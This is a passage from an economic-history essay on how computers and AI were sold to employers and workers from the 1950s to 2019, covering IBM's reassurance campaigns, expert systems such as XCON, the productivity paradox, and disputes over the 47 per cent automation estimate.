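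McCorduck (2019), in *This Could Be Important*, calls this account "the usual story" and says she first heard it from Samuel. In Samuel's version, Thomas Watson Sr. worried about scaring customers away, but NCCU's article identifies the president as his son, Thomas Watson Jr. Watson Sr. died in June 1956, before Bernstein had finished the chess program, so the two versions cannot describe exactly the same events.

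The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces an account in which Watson arranged for shareholders to see the checkers program, which was first shown on television in February 1956. In that account, he correctly predicted that IBM's stock would rise by fifteen points. Shareholders may have enjoyed the checkers program and later resented the chess program. Either way, investors and office managers had different interests, and a machine that impressed investors could still alarm an office manager.

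The evidence about the research itself is firmer. After the Dartmouth workshop, IBM welcomed John McCarthy, its main organiser, to its laboratories. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the company's interest then cooled, and an internal report of about 1960 argued strongly against broad support for AI, though work on checkers and chess continued. The council does not connect the report with customers' fears. In 1983 IBM's head of research, Ralph Gomory, gave McCorduck a different explanation. He said the company had no bias against AI but had seen little potential, until a few years earlier, in programs that reason with symbols. Gomory was defending his employer, but many scientists outside IBM had similar doubts.

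Later versions of the story are more dramatic. Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur and Stanford fellow, says in WNYC Studios' *Engineering Intelligence* that IBM closed its AI group because customers were nervous, then told its salesmen to say that computers do only what people program them to do. In a 2014 trade newsletter column, *Old Hephaestus Had A Bot, A.I.A.I.O*, Rozek relies heavily on Kaplan and adds that orders for the 701 "dried up" after Dartmouth.

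Rozek gives no source for this, and it is unlikely. IBM had already released the 704, the successor to the 701, by the time of the workshop. Rozek also credits the workshop with the 20-year forecast that Simon published in the 1960s. NCCU's article has errors too, including the claim that Samuel left to join IBM's competitors in Europe. He stayed with IBM until 1966 and helped set up its European laboratories. The sales campaign probably happened, although the evidence is mostly recollection. Nobody has shown that customers' fears ended IBM's AI research, which did not end entirely.

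The slogan lasted for decades. Creative Computing (1977) attacked it as a persistent "myth" that discouraged people from trying to build smarter machines, and McCorduck remembers full-page IBM advertisements from about 1981 that described computers as big dumb machines. The slogan was a good answer to people who feared a computer with a will of its own, but a poor one to clerks, because much of their work consisted of following instructions exactly.

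IBM also promoted a duller name for its business, "electronic data processing", which it introduced in the mid-1950s. Haigh explains in *Artificial Intelligence* that the term covered both computers and the older punched-card machines. A customer who already rented punched-card equipment could then see a computer as a faster version of it.

### *Desk Set*: a computer in the library

*Desk Set* (1957) is a romantic comedy whose audience included many office workers. IBM partly sponsored the film, supplied the machines on the set and provided operators and training. The plot came from a stage play, not from IBM.

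In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, Spencer Tracy plays Richard Sumner, an efficiency expert who comes to install a computer in a broadcasting network's reference library. Katharine Hepburn plays Bunny Watson, who runs the library. Her staff answer questions such as how much damage the spruce budworm does to American forests each year, and they immediately suspect Sumner of trying to put them out of work. Their suspicion seems to be confirmed when a computer dismisses the entire research staff, but the dismissals are a mistake and also include the head of the network and Sumner, who is not on the payroll. The network wanted its computers to help with the extra work from a coming merger, and the librarians keep their jobs.

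Much of the film's comedy comes from the computer's stupidity. When a technician asks it about the island of "Curfew" instead of Corfu, it malfunctions, and a hairpin is enough to fix it. Ensmenger thinks the film presents computers as useful but dim-witted servants, much like the "quick moron" of the sales campaign. He treats it as part of IBM's wider effort to calm the public and considers it a complete success for the company. One reviewer wrote that automation was "plainly no menace to Kate".

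Other office workers had less reason to feel reassured. Bunny keeps her job because she is exceptionally good at work that the computer does badly, and because the network expects to have more of that work. Neither was true of a typical payroll clerk. Ensmenger points out that the network has a second computer in its payroll department, where the staff have no one like Bunny to defend them. In real companies, early computers were most useful for simple tasks such as payroll. Ensmenger suspects that even casual viewers noticed how much the librarians' happy ending owed to Hepburn.

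### *The Paperwork Explosion*: machines should work

Ten years later IBM commissioned a five-minute film of its own, *The Paperwork Explosion* (1967). Jim Henson, now better known for the Muppets, directed it, and the electronic music pioneer Raymond Scott wrote the score. IBM presumably intended it for business customers, since it advertises particular office products. The main one was the MT/ST, a magnetic-tape typewriter that IBM had released in 1964. A typist could record a letter on the tape, make simple changes and have the machine print a clean copy. It was the first machine marketed as a "word processor".

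Ben Kafka's *Paperwork Explosion* describes the film in detail. Stacks of paper blow up and sail through a blue sky. Office workers complain, one after another, that they no longer have enough time or people to do the paperwork. Executives, secretaries, lawyers, foremen and many others have to spend more time on it. The film then presents IBM's equipment as the remedy, and a series of people repeat the message "Machines should work. People should think." faster and faster.

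In an older cartoon that Yood found, a boss shouts at an employee, "We don't pay you to think here, Morris!", because the firm has an electronic brain for that. IBM's film instead left the thinking to employees. It also avoided the subject of replacement by starting from a shortage of labour. If paperwork is growing faster than the staff, a machine can fill the gap without anyone having to leave. That premise was plausible in 1967, when American unemployment was below 4 per cent.

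The promise of less paperwork suited managers better than typists, because managers could use the time to think about the business, while typists were employed to do the paperwork. One speaker claims that with IBM's dictation equipment he can record four times as much thinking as he can by writing it down, which would have given a typist up to four times as much to type.

The last scene introduces the leisure narrative. An old man with a corncob pipe, who has commented throughout, says he doesn't do much work any more because, in his words, "I'm too busy thinking." Kafka interprets him as a visitor from a future in which machines do the work, and compares him to Marx's picture of people free to hunt in the morning and fish in the afternoon. We never learn what the man lives on. Kafka also wonders whether Henson was quietly mocking his client, since machines *should* work but often don't.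 This is only a possible reading, though many computer users in 1967 would have understood the joke.

### What the buyers counted

Before buying a computer, companies typically did a feasibility study to find out whether the machine would be worth its cost. Engineers asked office workers to explain the routine parts of their jobs and looked for functions to automate. Yood argues that these interviews frightened workers, even where senior managers had promised that nobody would lose their job, because "all the signs suggested otherwise."

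The arithmetic of such a study explains the fear. Suppose a computer costs $120,000 a year to rent and run, and a clerk costs $4,000. The computer saves money only if it does the work of more than 30 clerks. If the company keeps all its clerks and has no more work for them, its costs rise by $120,000 a year. It can save money without dismissing anyone by leaving jobs empty when clerks resign, or by handling more business with the same staff.

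Many companies seem to have avoided layoffs. Penn State cites a 1961 Bureau of Labor Statistics study of 20 companies where a large computer had affected 2,800 employees. Only nine of those employees, or about one in 300, were out of work as a result. Yood considers the figure a little misleading, because some companies moved people to other departments and relied on marriage and pregnancy to reduce the number of women they employed. A count of layoffs leaves out the women who left this way and anyone the companies would have hired to replace them.

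The savings were often disappointing as well. Yood writes that by the late 1950s computers had clearly not produced the rapid gains in office productivity that salesmen had promised. The early machines were too limited, even routine business decisions involved personal dealings that were hard to program, and senior executives did not want to hand their data to young computer managers. Any fear of computers did not stop companies from buying them. The United States had about 5,400 computers in 1960 and more than 74,000 in 1970, which makes it doubtful that the "giant brain" image was the biggest obstacle, as Yood suggests it may have been.

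In 1968 the Research Institute of America found that only half of corporate computer users were convinced their investment had paid off, and the consultants McKinsey reported that computer projects were in trouble at all but a few exceptional companies. Ensmenger, who cites both, notes that firms had done well with clerical tasks and then expected too much when they moved on to planning and management. In 1969 American firms spent $7 billion on computers and related equipment and another $14 billion on computer personnel and materials. Some of the $14 billion paid programmers and operators, whose occupations had barely existed 20 years earlier. This creation of new work, known as the reinstatement effect, reduced the saving a company could expect from needing fewer clerks.

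### Clerical employment from 1950 to 1970

The US census counted about 7 million clerical workers in 1950 and about 14 million in 1970. Their share of the labour force grew from roughly one in eight to more than one in six. Clerical employment grew faster in the 1960s, when computers were spreading quickly, than in the 1950s.

The replacement narrative was therefore wrong about clerical work as a whole in these two decades. Ensmenger similarly concludes that computers did not displace workers on a large scale outside a small number of occupations. Computers may still have saved labour. If paperwork tripled while the number of clerks doubled to 14 million, for example, each clerk would have handled 50% more, and without that gain employers would have needed 21 million clerks.

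In its films, IBM attributed the safety of office jobs to the limits of machines and the special abilities of people. But clerks also benefited from a growing economy that needed more records, letters and bills, and from computers that saved less labour than salesmen had claimed. The growth in office jobs therefore does not prove that IBM's reassurances were well founded.

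## Office automation, expert systems and the missing productivity, 1970 to 2000

By the 1970s many companies had put payroll and billing on computers, and manufacturers wanted to sell to the rest of the office. They sold word processors, electronic mail and desktop terminals under the name "office automation". In 1975 *Business Week* ran a long report on "the office of the future" that discussed whether paper would disappear from it. In the manufacturers' version of the productivity narrative, the same staff would get more work done.

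### One-third of a secretary

In *The Office as a System*, Michael Hammer, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called office automation "an advertising slogan". He said vendors typically justified their equipment by promising to save one-third of a secretary, a claim he questioned. A company with one secretary still pays a whole salary after buying the machine, and may gain nothing from the time saved. Hammer described a government agency whose secretaries became 20 per cent more productive and used the extra time to give tours of the word processing centre.

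When such savings failed to appear, vendors promised to make professional staff more productive instead. The financial case looked better, since saving 10 per cent of a $60,000 professional's time is worth as much as saving a third of an $18,000 secretary's. The claim was also harder to disprove, because nobody had a good measure of what a professional produced.

Hammer wanted companies to redesign the whole office before buying equipment. A purchasing office, for example, exists to turn requests into orders, and typing is only a means to that end. He wanted managers to watch how the office works, remove unnecessary steps and then choose equipment for the rest. He illustrated this with a story about British coastal guns at the start of the Second World War. Trucks had replaced the horses that pulled the guns, but the crews had become no faster. Two of the five men in each crew still stood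 at attention during firing because their job had been to hold the horses. Nobody knew the reason until an old colonel explained it.

Hammer gave a rough estimate in a talk that redesign produced 80 per cent of the benefit and equipment the other 20. He later described an example in a 1990 article in the *Harvard Business Review*. Ford's accounts payable department in North America employed more than 500 people. Ford had hoped to cut that number by 20 per cent with new computers, but then learned that Mazda, a smaller company, needed only five people for the same job. Ford's clerks spent much of their time on cases where the order, the delivery record and the supplier's invoice disagreed, so Ford abolished the invoice. Staff at the loading dock instead checked each delivery against the order in a database, the computer issued payment if the two matched, and the department shrank by 75 per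 cent.

Redesign could therefore threaten far more jobs than a better typewriter did. In the earlier talk, Hammer had mocked both sides of the argument about office work. Labour organisers warned that the office would become a factory, while vendors promised an end to boring work, with everyone free to think all day, much as in IBM's film of 1967. He thought either could happen, depending on how managers designed the jobs.

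### XCON and the cost of keeping an expert

In the 1980s computer companies also began to sell software for specialists' work. An expert system is a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Its builders interview a specialist and write the reasoning as statements of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". In an exhibit of 1985 and 1986, the Computer Museum counted several hundred such systems in industry. Their uses ranged from planning space missions to advising on how to can soup.

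The showpiece was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, used to check its orders. Customers chose from a huge range of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Technical editors corrected the orders and wrote assembly instructions, but they could not keep up, and several attempts to automate the job had failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, which was first called R1. According to McDermott (1980), it worked out what changes an order needed and drew diagrams of how the components fitted together.

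In a simplified example, a customer orders a disk drive but no cable. One rule adds the missing cable. Another puts the drive in a cabinet if there is enough space and power, and a third adds a cabinet if there is not. The program finds a rule whose conditions match the current order, uses it to update the order and repeats until the design is complete. The actual rules were more detailed, and teaching notes from the University of Auckland reproduce one about fitting a disk into a cabinet as an example of the "mind-numbing triviality" of the decisions involved.

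By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders and was right 95 to 98 per cent of the time, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Middlesex and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* both put the savings at $25 million a year. The Auckland notes give about $40 million, which they say Digital "asserted", and add that the program cost many millions. Digital, the main supplier of computers to AI researchers in the 1970s, had a commercial interest in a high figure because XCON's success gave it a reputation as a leader in industrial AI just as it was entering the market for AI software.

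The lower figure is at least plausible. If Digital processed the 80,000 orders over about six years, $25 million a year is a little under $1,900 an order, for machines that often cost more than $100,000. Much of this saving could have come from avoiding mistakes, since one missing cable could delay an installation for weeks. It is less clear whether either figure allows for the cost of upkeep.

In *R1 And Beyond*, an account of his work at Digital, Stephen Polit called maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON came to Digital from Carnegie Mellon in 1980 with about 750 rules. The engineers assigned to maintain it were not AI specialists and did not know its programming language, so they needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could take over. By 1984 XCON had 2,500 rules, and Digital had set up a training programme with a 14-week course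 followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

XCON grew to about 6,200 rules. Digital estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of its product knowledge changed each year (Wright, 1993). If the rules changed at the same rate, staff had to revise 2,500 to 3,100 of them a year, or at least ten every working day. Digital eventually developed a new programming language to make the rules easier to change.

A saving of $25 million would pay for 250 maintenance staff at $100,000 each, so XCON was probably still worthwhile. A smaller company with the same upkeep problem could easily have lost money. Maintaining XCON also created new work, which offset part of the labour it saved. Polit describes the technical editors as a bottleneck and a source of knowledge, but does not say whether any of them lost their jobs.

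### The expert company

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had helped invent expert systems and had co-founded companies that sold them, took this case to executives. In 1988 he, Pamela McCorduck and H. Penny Nii published *The Rise of the Expert Company*, which had "Higher Productivity and Profits" in its subtitle. The book covered more than twenty companies. Its chapters usually started with a business problem, described how an enthusiast inside the company had won over the management, and gave the resulting savings. The book contained little about the programming, but it reported companies' claims of tenfold productivity gains, which readers could use to alarm a board of directors.

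An executive at the chemical company Du Pont said that a typical system took one person a month to build and saved $100,000 a year. Seventy systems were in routine use and had returned seven times their cost on average. Du Pont's experience suggests that a company could do well by automating narrow decisions with small programs, without building a system as large as XCON.

The consultants Butler Cox (1987) also wrote for senior managers, alerting them to the "threats and opportunities" of expert systems and telling them what action to take immediately. The threat was presumably that competitors would adopt the systems first.

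*The Rise of the Expert Company* devoted "only one vague paragraph" to workers whose jobs the computers would take, according to a Los Angeles Times review (1988). Other reviewers complained that many expert systems never got beyond demonstrations, and that the book did not explain why some succeeded and others failed. Because the book is a collection of successes, it cannot show what the average buyer gained.

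### Computers everywhere except in the statistics

The economist Robert Solow, who had served on President Johnson's automation commission in the 1960s, wrote in a 1987 book review for the *New York Times*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The line became the best-known statement of the productivity paradox, a term commentators have since revived for generative AI.

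US labour productivity outside farming grew at roughly these rates:

| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 to 1973 | 2.7 per cent | 26 |
| 1973 to 1995 | 1.5 per cent | 47 |
| 1995 to 2004 | 2.8 per cent | 25 |

If output per hour had kept growing at its earlier rate after 1973, it would have been about 30 per cent higher by 1995. Computers can hardly have caused the slowdown, which began years before most office workers had one. But companies spent heavily on computers for two decades without ending the slowdown.

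Mismeasurement may explain part of the missing productivity. For example, a cash machine lets people withdraw money at midnight, but the bank's measured output may not rise. Zvi Griliches pointed out in 1994 that most computer investment had gone into industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance. Two years later, a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the US consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year, which would make measured real growth too low. But such errors also existed before 1973. To explain the slowdown, they would have had to grow by about 1.2 points a year, and the evidence for such a large increase is weak.

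In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors, and argued that companies needed time to reorganise before computers would make them much more productive. Early factory owners often replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the factory to suit the work. Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did not supply half the power used in American factories until around 1920.

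Evidence from individual companies supports David's argument. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt studied 527 large American firms between 1987 and 1994. Over a single year, computers contributed about as much to output as their cost would suggest. Over five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed this to the changes firms made alongside their investment in computers.

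People may also have expected too much of a small investment. A type of equipment adds to growth roughly in proportion to its share of national income. If computers earned 1 per cent of national income and their stock grew by 20 per cent a year, they would add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which is easy to miss. The gains from successful expert systems were smaller still. The $25 million that XCON saved was about 0.3 per cent of Digital's sales in 1986. Even 500 systems as good as XCON would have saved $12.5 billion, or less than 0.3 per cent of American output that year, and this would have been a single gain spread over the years it took to install them.

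Finally, companies may have wasted much of the money. Hammer visited a New York law firm that had bought many word processors and still employed one secretary for every two lawyers. Legal briefs that used to go through three drafts now went through forty, and the managing partner did not know whether they were better. Even if they were, opposing lawyers could buy word processors too, and the benefit of the extra drafts might then cancel out. Brynjolfsson and Hitt's results make it unlikely that waste was typical of large firms, since on average the computers covered their cost even in the short run.

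The acceleration in productivity growth after 1995 best fits the explanations that the benefits of computers were delayed and that companies had previously had too few of them to make much difference. By then companies had far more computers, which were improving quickly. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, economists at the Federal Reserve, estimated in 2000 that making and using information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the acceleration. The consultants McKinsey found in 2001 that nearly all of the acceleration came from six industries. One was retailing, where Walmart had reorganised its stores and deliveries and competitors had copied it, so reorganisation contributed as well as computers. Productivity growth slowed again after about 2004 even though computers kept spreading, so the end of the delay did not raise the growth rate permanently.

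### Horses and the end of work

While vendors promised executives more output, some writers told the public that there would soon be too little work. In "The Distribution of Work and Income", a 1982 article in *Scientific American*, the Nobel laureate economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors and trucks had reduced the number of horses and mules on American farms from more than 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Shiller calls the comparison the flipside of Ricardo's example, in which horses replaced farm workers.

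The comparison with horses weakens the common reassurance that workers will find new jobs because they always have. Horses had survived earlier inventions, and railways had even created more work for them, carrying goods to and from stations. That record did not protect them once machines could do nearly everything they did. But people can learn new occupations, own shares in the machines and vote for a different distribution of income. Leontief relied on the last of these. He wanted shorter working hours to spread the remaining work, with extra income to make up for lost wages. His proposal combined the replacement and leisure narratives, as Theobald had done in the 1960s.

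American unemployment was about 10 per cent when the article appeared, during a severe recession. It had fallen to 5.6 per cent by 1995, when Jeremy Rifkin published *The End of Work*. By then large companies were cutting office staff, often in the name of the "reengineering" that Hammer had made popular, and many middle-income workers' pay had grown little in two decades.

Rifkin predicted that unemployment would rise worldwide as information technology eliminated tens of millions of jobs in farming, manufacturing and services. He expected factory, retail and wholesale workers to suffer most, while a small elite of managers and specialists did well. He wanted a shorter working week and government support for jobs in voluntary and community organisations, funded by cuts in military spending and a tax on non-essential goods.

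The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for the next five years went the other way.

| United States | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 5.6 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| Jobs outside farming | 117 million | 132 million |
| Manufacturing jobs | 17.2 million | 17.3 million |
| Share of people aged 16 and over in work | 62.9 per cent | 64.4 per cent |

Retail and wholesale employment also rose. Unemployment in the fifteen countries then in the European Union fell from about 10 per cent to about 8.

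The productivity figures are even stronger evidence against Rifkin's argument. Before 1995, when machines were supposedly replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour was growing at little more than half its earlier rate. When that growth sped up, employment rose too, because the American economy grew faster than output per hour, by more than 4 per cent a year in the late 1990s.

Five years of boom could not disprove a prediction with no clear deadline, and investors' enthusiasm for internet companies had added to demand for workers. Rifkin's forecast for factories soon looked more accurate, as American manufacturers cut nearly 3 million jobs between 2000 and 2003. A recession and growing imports from China were also responsible for those losses. Unemployment still averaged 6 per cent in 2003, well below its level when Leontief compared workers to horses.

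## Robots and the 47 per cent estimate, 2011 to 2019

American employers cut almost 9 million jobs between early 2008 and early 2010, and unemployment reached 10 per cent. By 2011 the country was producing slightly more than before the recession, with about 6 million fewer people at work. This made it easy to conclude that machines were doing the work of people who had lost their jobs.

### Why the fear came back

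Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gave the replacement narrative its new form in *Race Against the Machine*, a short book they self-published in 2011. They argued that computers were improving faster than workers and companies could adapt, and used driving as one example. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane had doubted that anyone could write down the rules for turning left across oncoming traffic. Six years later Google announced that it had converted several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Programmers no longer had to write down every rule, because machine-learning systems could find patterns in many examples.

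Brynjolfsson and McAfee wanted better education, more new companies and jobs in which people worked with machines, and they did not predict the end of work. Martin Ford, a Silicon Valley software entrepreneur, was gloomier in *Rise of the Robots* (2015). He doubted that education would help much, since software was starting to do graduates' work too. Ford recalled the Triple Revolution memorandum of 1964, repeated its warning that people without wages cannot buy what machines produce, and proposed a basic income. His book won the *Financial Times* and McKinsey prize for business book of the year, so this time executives were reading the replacement narrative too.

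Weak demand was the obvious alternative explanation for the missing jobs, as it had been in the early 1960s. Households were paying off debts and spending less. Output per hour grew quickly in 2009 and 2010, which fit the argument that machines were replacing workers, but it hardly grew in 2011, when Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book came out.

### From 70 labels to 47 per cent

The most famous number in the debate, 47 per cent, came from *The Future of Employment* (2013). In it, two Oxford researchers, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, estimated what share of American jobs computers and robots could do.

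Frey and Osborne began with a workshop of machine-learning researchers and O*NET, a US government database that describes the tasks in each occupation. The group considered whether "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all the tasks of a job, given enough data. They labelled the 70 occupations they felt most confident about, giving each a 1 if they thought machines could do every task and a 0 otherwise.

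To extend these labels to other occupations, Frey and Osborne identified three kinds of work that were difficult for machines: handling objects in untidy surroundings, creative work, and work that depends on understanding people. They used nine O*NET ratings to represent these difficulties. On the manual dexterity rating, for example, screwing in a light bulb is a low level and open-heart surgery is a high one.

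A statistical classifier learned how the nine ratings related to the 70 labels. It assumed that occupations with similar ratings probably deserved similar labels, and gave each of 702 occupations a score, f. A standard formula converted the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−f)

Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was above 70 per cent. In 2010 these occupations employed about 65 million people, or 47 per cent of the US workforce in employment. Another 19 per cent worked in medium-risk occupations and 33 per cent in low-risk ones. The high-risk group included most workers in transport, office support and factory production, and low-paid occupations were generally more at risk than well-paid ones.

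To test the classifier, they trained it on half of the labelled occupations and compared its predictions with the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first as more automatable about nine times out of ten. But this only shows that the classifier could reproduce the workshop's opinions, since no occupation in the test had actually been automated.

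Some of those opinions look doubtful. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, point out that the workshop labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although their tasks include interviewing staff and giving advice. Assuming that data would be available also left out the work of collecting it, which is a large part of many skilled jobs. Occupations that needed more dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation, even though Frey and Osborne had listed dexterity as an obstacle.

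The 70 per cent threshold was also a choice. Coelli and Borland recalculated the share of workers above various thresholds, using slightly different employment figures.

| Probability that counts as high risk | Share of US workers |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent or more | 64 per cent |
| 70 per cent or more | 48 per cent |
| 90 per cent or more | 31 per cent |

### How "could" became "will"

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They said they did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear, which would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They also left out any new jobs technology might create. In the terms economists now use, they measured exposure, not net job loss.

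Journalists often dropped these conditions. Raw Story's *Governments warned* (2014) said that robots "may take half our jobs in 20 years". Later that year Frey and Osborne worked with the consultants Deloitte on a similar estimate for Britain, which put about a third of jobs at high risk. Bentley (2014) reported it in the London business paper *City AM* under the headline *10.8m jobs set to be replaced by robots*, though his first sentence said only that the jobs "could be replaced". A partner at Deloitte, which sells advice on adapting to such changes, told businesses and governments to prepare or risk "avoidable unemployment", as quoted in Oxford Martin School's *Technology threatens third of UK jobs, study suggests*.

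Critics of the estimate misquoted it as well. *Oops, the Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen* (2022), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours new technology, gives it as "47 percent of jobs will be destroyed". Even an article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics calls it a forecast that total jobs would fall by 47 per cent in 20 years.

Frey and Osborne were partly responsible for this. Their paper also says that high-probability occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". In their 2018 reply to critics, *Automation and the future of work*, they wrote that the study "wasn't even a prediction". Two years later Frey told the New Statesman it was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

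The stronger version was useful to people who wanted large reforms. According to the New Statesman, one of the main designers of Finland's 2017–2018 basic income trial cited the study. Oxford also had a reason to stress the study's influence. Its submission to the Research Excellence Framework, Britain's official assessment of university research, credited Frey and Osborne with rekindling a worldwide debate.

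### Why another method gave 9 per cent

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that machines take over tasks, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. They used a survey in which workers described what they did. From the American answers, they estimated which tasks and other characteristics went with high Frey and Osborne probabilities, then calculated a probability for each worker. Only 9 per cent of American workers were above the 70 per cent threshold. The average across 21 OECD countries was also 9 per cent, with national figures ranging from 6 per cent in South Korea to 12 per cent in Austria.

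Bookkeeping clerks illustrate the objection. Frey and Osborne gave them a 98 per cent probability of automation, but only 24 per cent of them did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The same was true of only 4 per cent of shop salespeople, whose estimated probability of automation was 92 per cent.

The method can matter a lot. Suppose a town has 50 clerks and 50 nurses. Ten of the clerks only enter data, and the other 40 also deal with customers.

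| Workers | Probability for each worker | Probability for the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 data-entry clerks | 96 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 40 clerks who deal with customers | 66 per cent | 72 per cent |
| 50 nurses | 10 per cent | 10 per cent |

The average clerk's job has a 72 per cent probability of automation. If we score the whole occupation, all 50 clerks are above the high-risk threshold, and half the town is at high risk. If we score each worker, only the ten data-entry clerks are above it, and 10 per cent of the town is at high risk. The technology and the average risk are the same in both cases. Many of the clerks who drop out of the high-risk group could still see much of their work change.

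In their 2018 reply, Frey and Osborne criticised the 9 per cent estimate for also using workers' sex, education and income. A woman with a doctorate who drives a taxi would then seem safer from self-driving cars than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. They also argued that employers can simplify tasks to suit a machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, but nearly all farms in rich countries eventually adopted the tractor.

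Coelli and Borland, who were also critical of the 47 per cent figure, doubted the usual explanation that the gap between the estimates came from differences between workers in the same occupation. They thought the lower figure was mainly a result of the survey sorting workers into only 39 broad groups, which blurs the differences between occupations. If so, the town example explains how the two methods can disagree better than it explains why these two estimates did.

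The OECD produced another estimate in 2018 that did not use workers' sex or education. It put 14 per cent of jobs across its members at high risk of automation. Raphaela Hyee gives its figure for the United States as 10 per cent. Frey and Osborne noted that the median job in that study still had a 48 per cent chance of being automated. All these estimates ultimately depended on the same 70 labels, so the lower figures are not independent evidence that the first one was wrong.

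### Watson and the language of augmentation

While the public read about robots taking half of all jobs, IBM was selling artificial intelligence to executives. Its Watson system beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on television in February 2011. One of them, Ken Jennings, wrote afterwards that quiz contestants might be the first workers Watson made redundant but would not be the last. IBM had been nervous about impressive machines in the 1950s, but in 2014 it set up a Watson division and promised to invest $1 billion in it. Its television advertisements showed Watson chatting with celebrities such as Bob Dylan.

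IBM preferred to talk about augmentation, meaning AI that helps workers do their jobs instead of replacing them. In January 2017 its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, announced principles for AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos, including that the purpose of IBM's systems was to "augment human intelligence". Although IBM was now selling Watson to do some of the thinking, the message resembled the company's 1967 slogan about machines working and people thinking.

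That same month a Japanese insurer, Fukoku Mutual Life, was installing a system that used Watson to read medical documents and help calculate payouts. The Mainichi newspaper and The Guardian reported that it would replace 34 employees. The system cost 200 million yen, plus 15 million a year to run, and Fukoku expected it to save 140 million yen a year. On those figures it would pay for itself in about 19 months. The saving is about 4.1 million yen a year per replaced employee, close to an average Japanese salary, so it probably depended on no longer paying them.

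Elsewhere, Watson did too little to threaten anyone's job. The University of Texas spent $62 million on a project to have it advise doctors at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, but had put the project on hold by the time auditors reported on it in 2017. The auditors examined the spending and contracts rather than the quality of the advice, but the hospital was not using the system to treat patients.

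### Software robots and full-time equivalents

Sellers of office software were more direct about labour. A software robot is a program that operates other programs much as a clerk would, for example by opening an email, copying a customer's details into a form and pressing a button. The British company Blue Prism popularised the name "robotic process automation" for this in the early 2010s and later sold its robots as a "digital workforce". Its main competitors were UiPath and Automation Anywhere.

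Vendors and consultants usually expressed the savings in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is the work of one full-time employee. If 50 clerks each work 40 hours a week and a robot saves each of them six, the total is 300 hours a week, or 7.5 FTEs. At $50,000 per FTE, a salesman can present this as $375,000 a year. But the company may save nothing, because no clerk's job has disappeared. Hammer made the same objection when vendors promised to save a third of a secretary.

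The industry also compared the robot with an employee, commonly claiming that it cost a ninth as much as an office worker in a rich country and a third as much as one in an offshore centre such as India. The message for staff was gentler. Leslie Willcocks of the London School of Economics, who studied companies that used the software, said it "takes the robot out of the human" by removing dreary work. Both messages could be true in a growing company, but in a shrinking one the FTEs saved would probably lead to redundancies. Willcocks later gave a talk, summarised in LSE's *No, Robots Aren't Destroying Half of All Jobs*, on why the 47 per cent figure needed qualifying.

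The market for robotic process automation software was small. The research firm Gartner put its worldwide revenue at $846 million in 2018. If a robot cost $10,000 a year and did the work of three clerks, that revenue would pay for enough robots to replace about 250,000 clerks worldwide, compared with the 65 million people in Frey and Osborne's high-risk group in the United States alone.

### Jobs and productivity up to 2019

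The American economy created jobs throughout the years in which these forecasts were popular, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' yearly averages show.

| United States | 2011 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 8.9 per cent | 3.7 per cent |
| Jobs outside farming | 132 million | 151 million |
| Manufacturing jobs | 11.7 million | 12.8 million |
| Share of people aged 16 and over in work | 58.4 per cent | 60.8 per cent |

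This recovery, like the one after the 1964 tax cut, is strong evidence that weak demand, not machines, had caused most of the earlier unemployment. It is weaker evidence against Frey and Osborne's estimate, because an occupation can shrink while total employment grows, though ITIF, for example, treats the 16 million jobs the country added after 2013 as a refutation.

Productivity gives a better idea of how quickly machines were taking over work. If 47 per cent of jobs had disappeared over 20 years, with output and hours per worker unchanged, the remaining 53 per cent of workers would have had to produce as much as everybody did before, and output per hour would have grown by about 3.2 per cent a year. It grew by only about 1 per cent a year between 2011 and 2019, slower than during the productivity paradox of the 1970s and 1980s.

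The productivity gains promised to executives had therefore not appeared either, at least in the economy as a whole. By 2017 Brynjolfsson was writing, with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, about a "modern productivity paradox". They favoured the explanation that companies would need years to reorganise around AI. This was reasonable given the history of electric motors and office computers, but it also meant that neither the fears nor the sales promises of the 2010s had yet come true on a large scale.

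### Did the high-risk occupations shrink?

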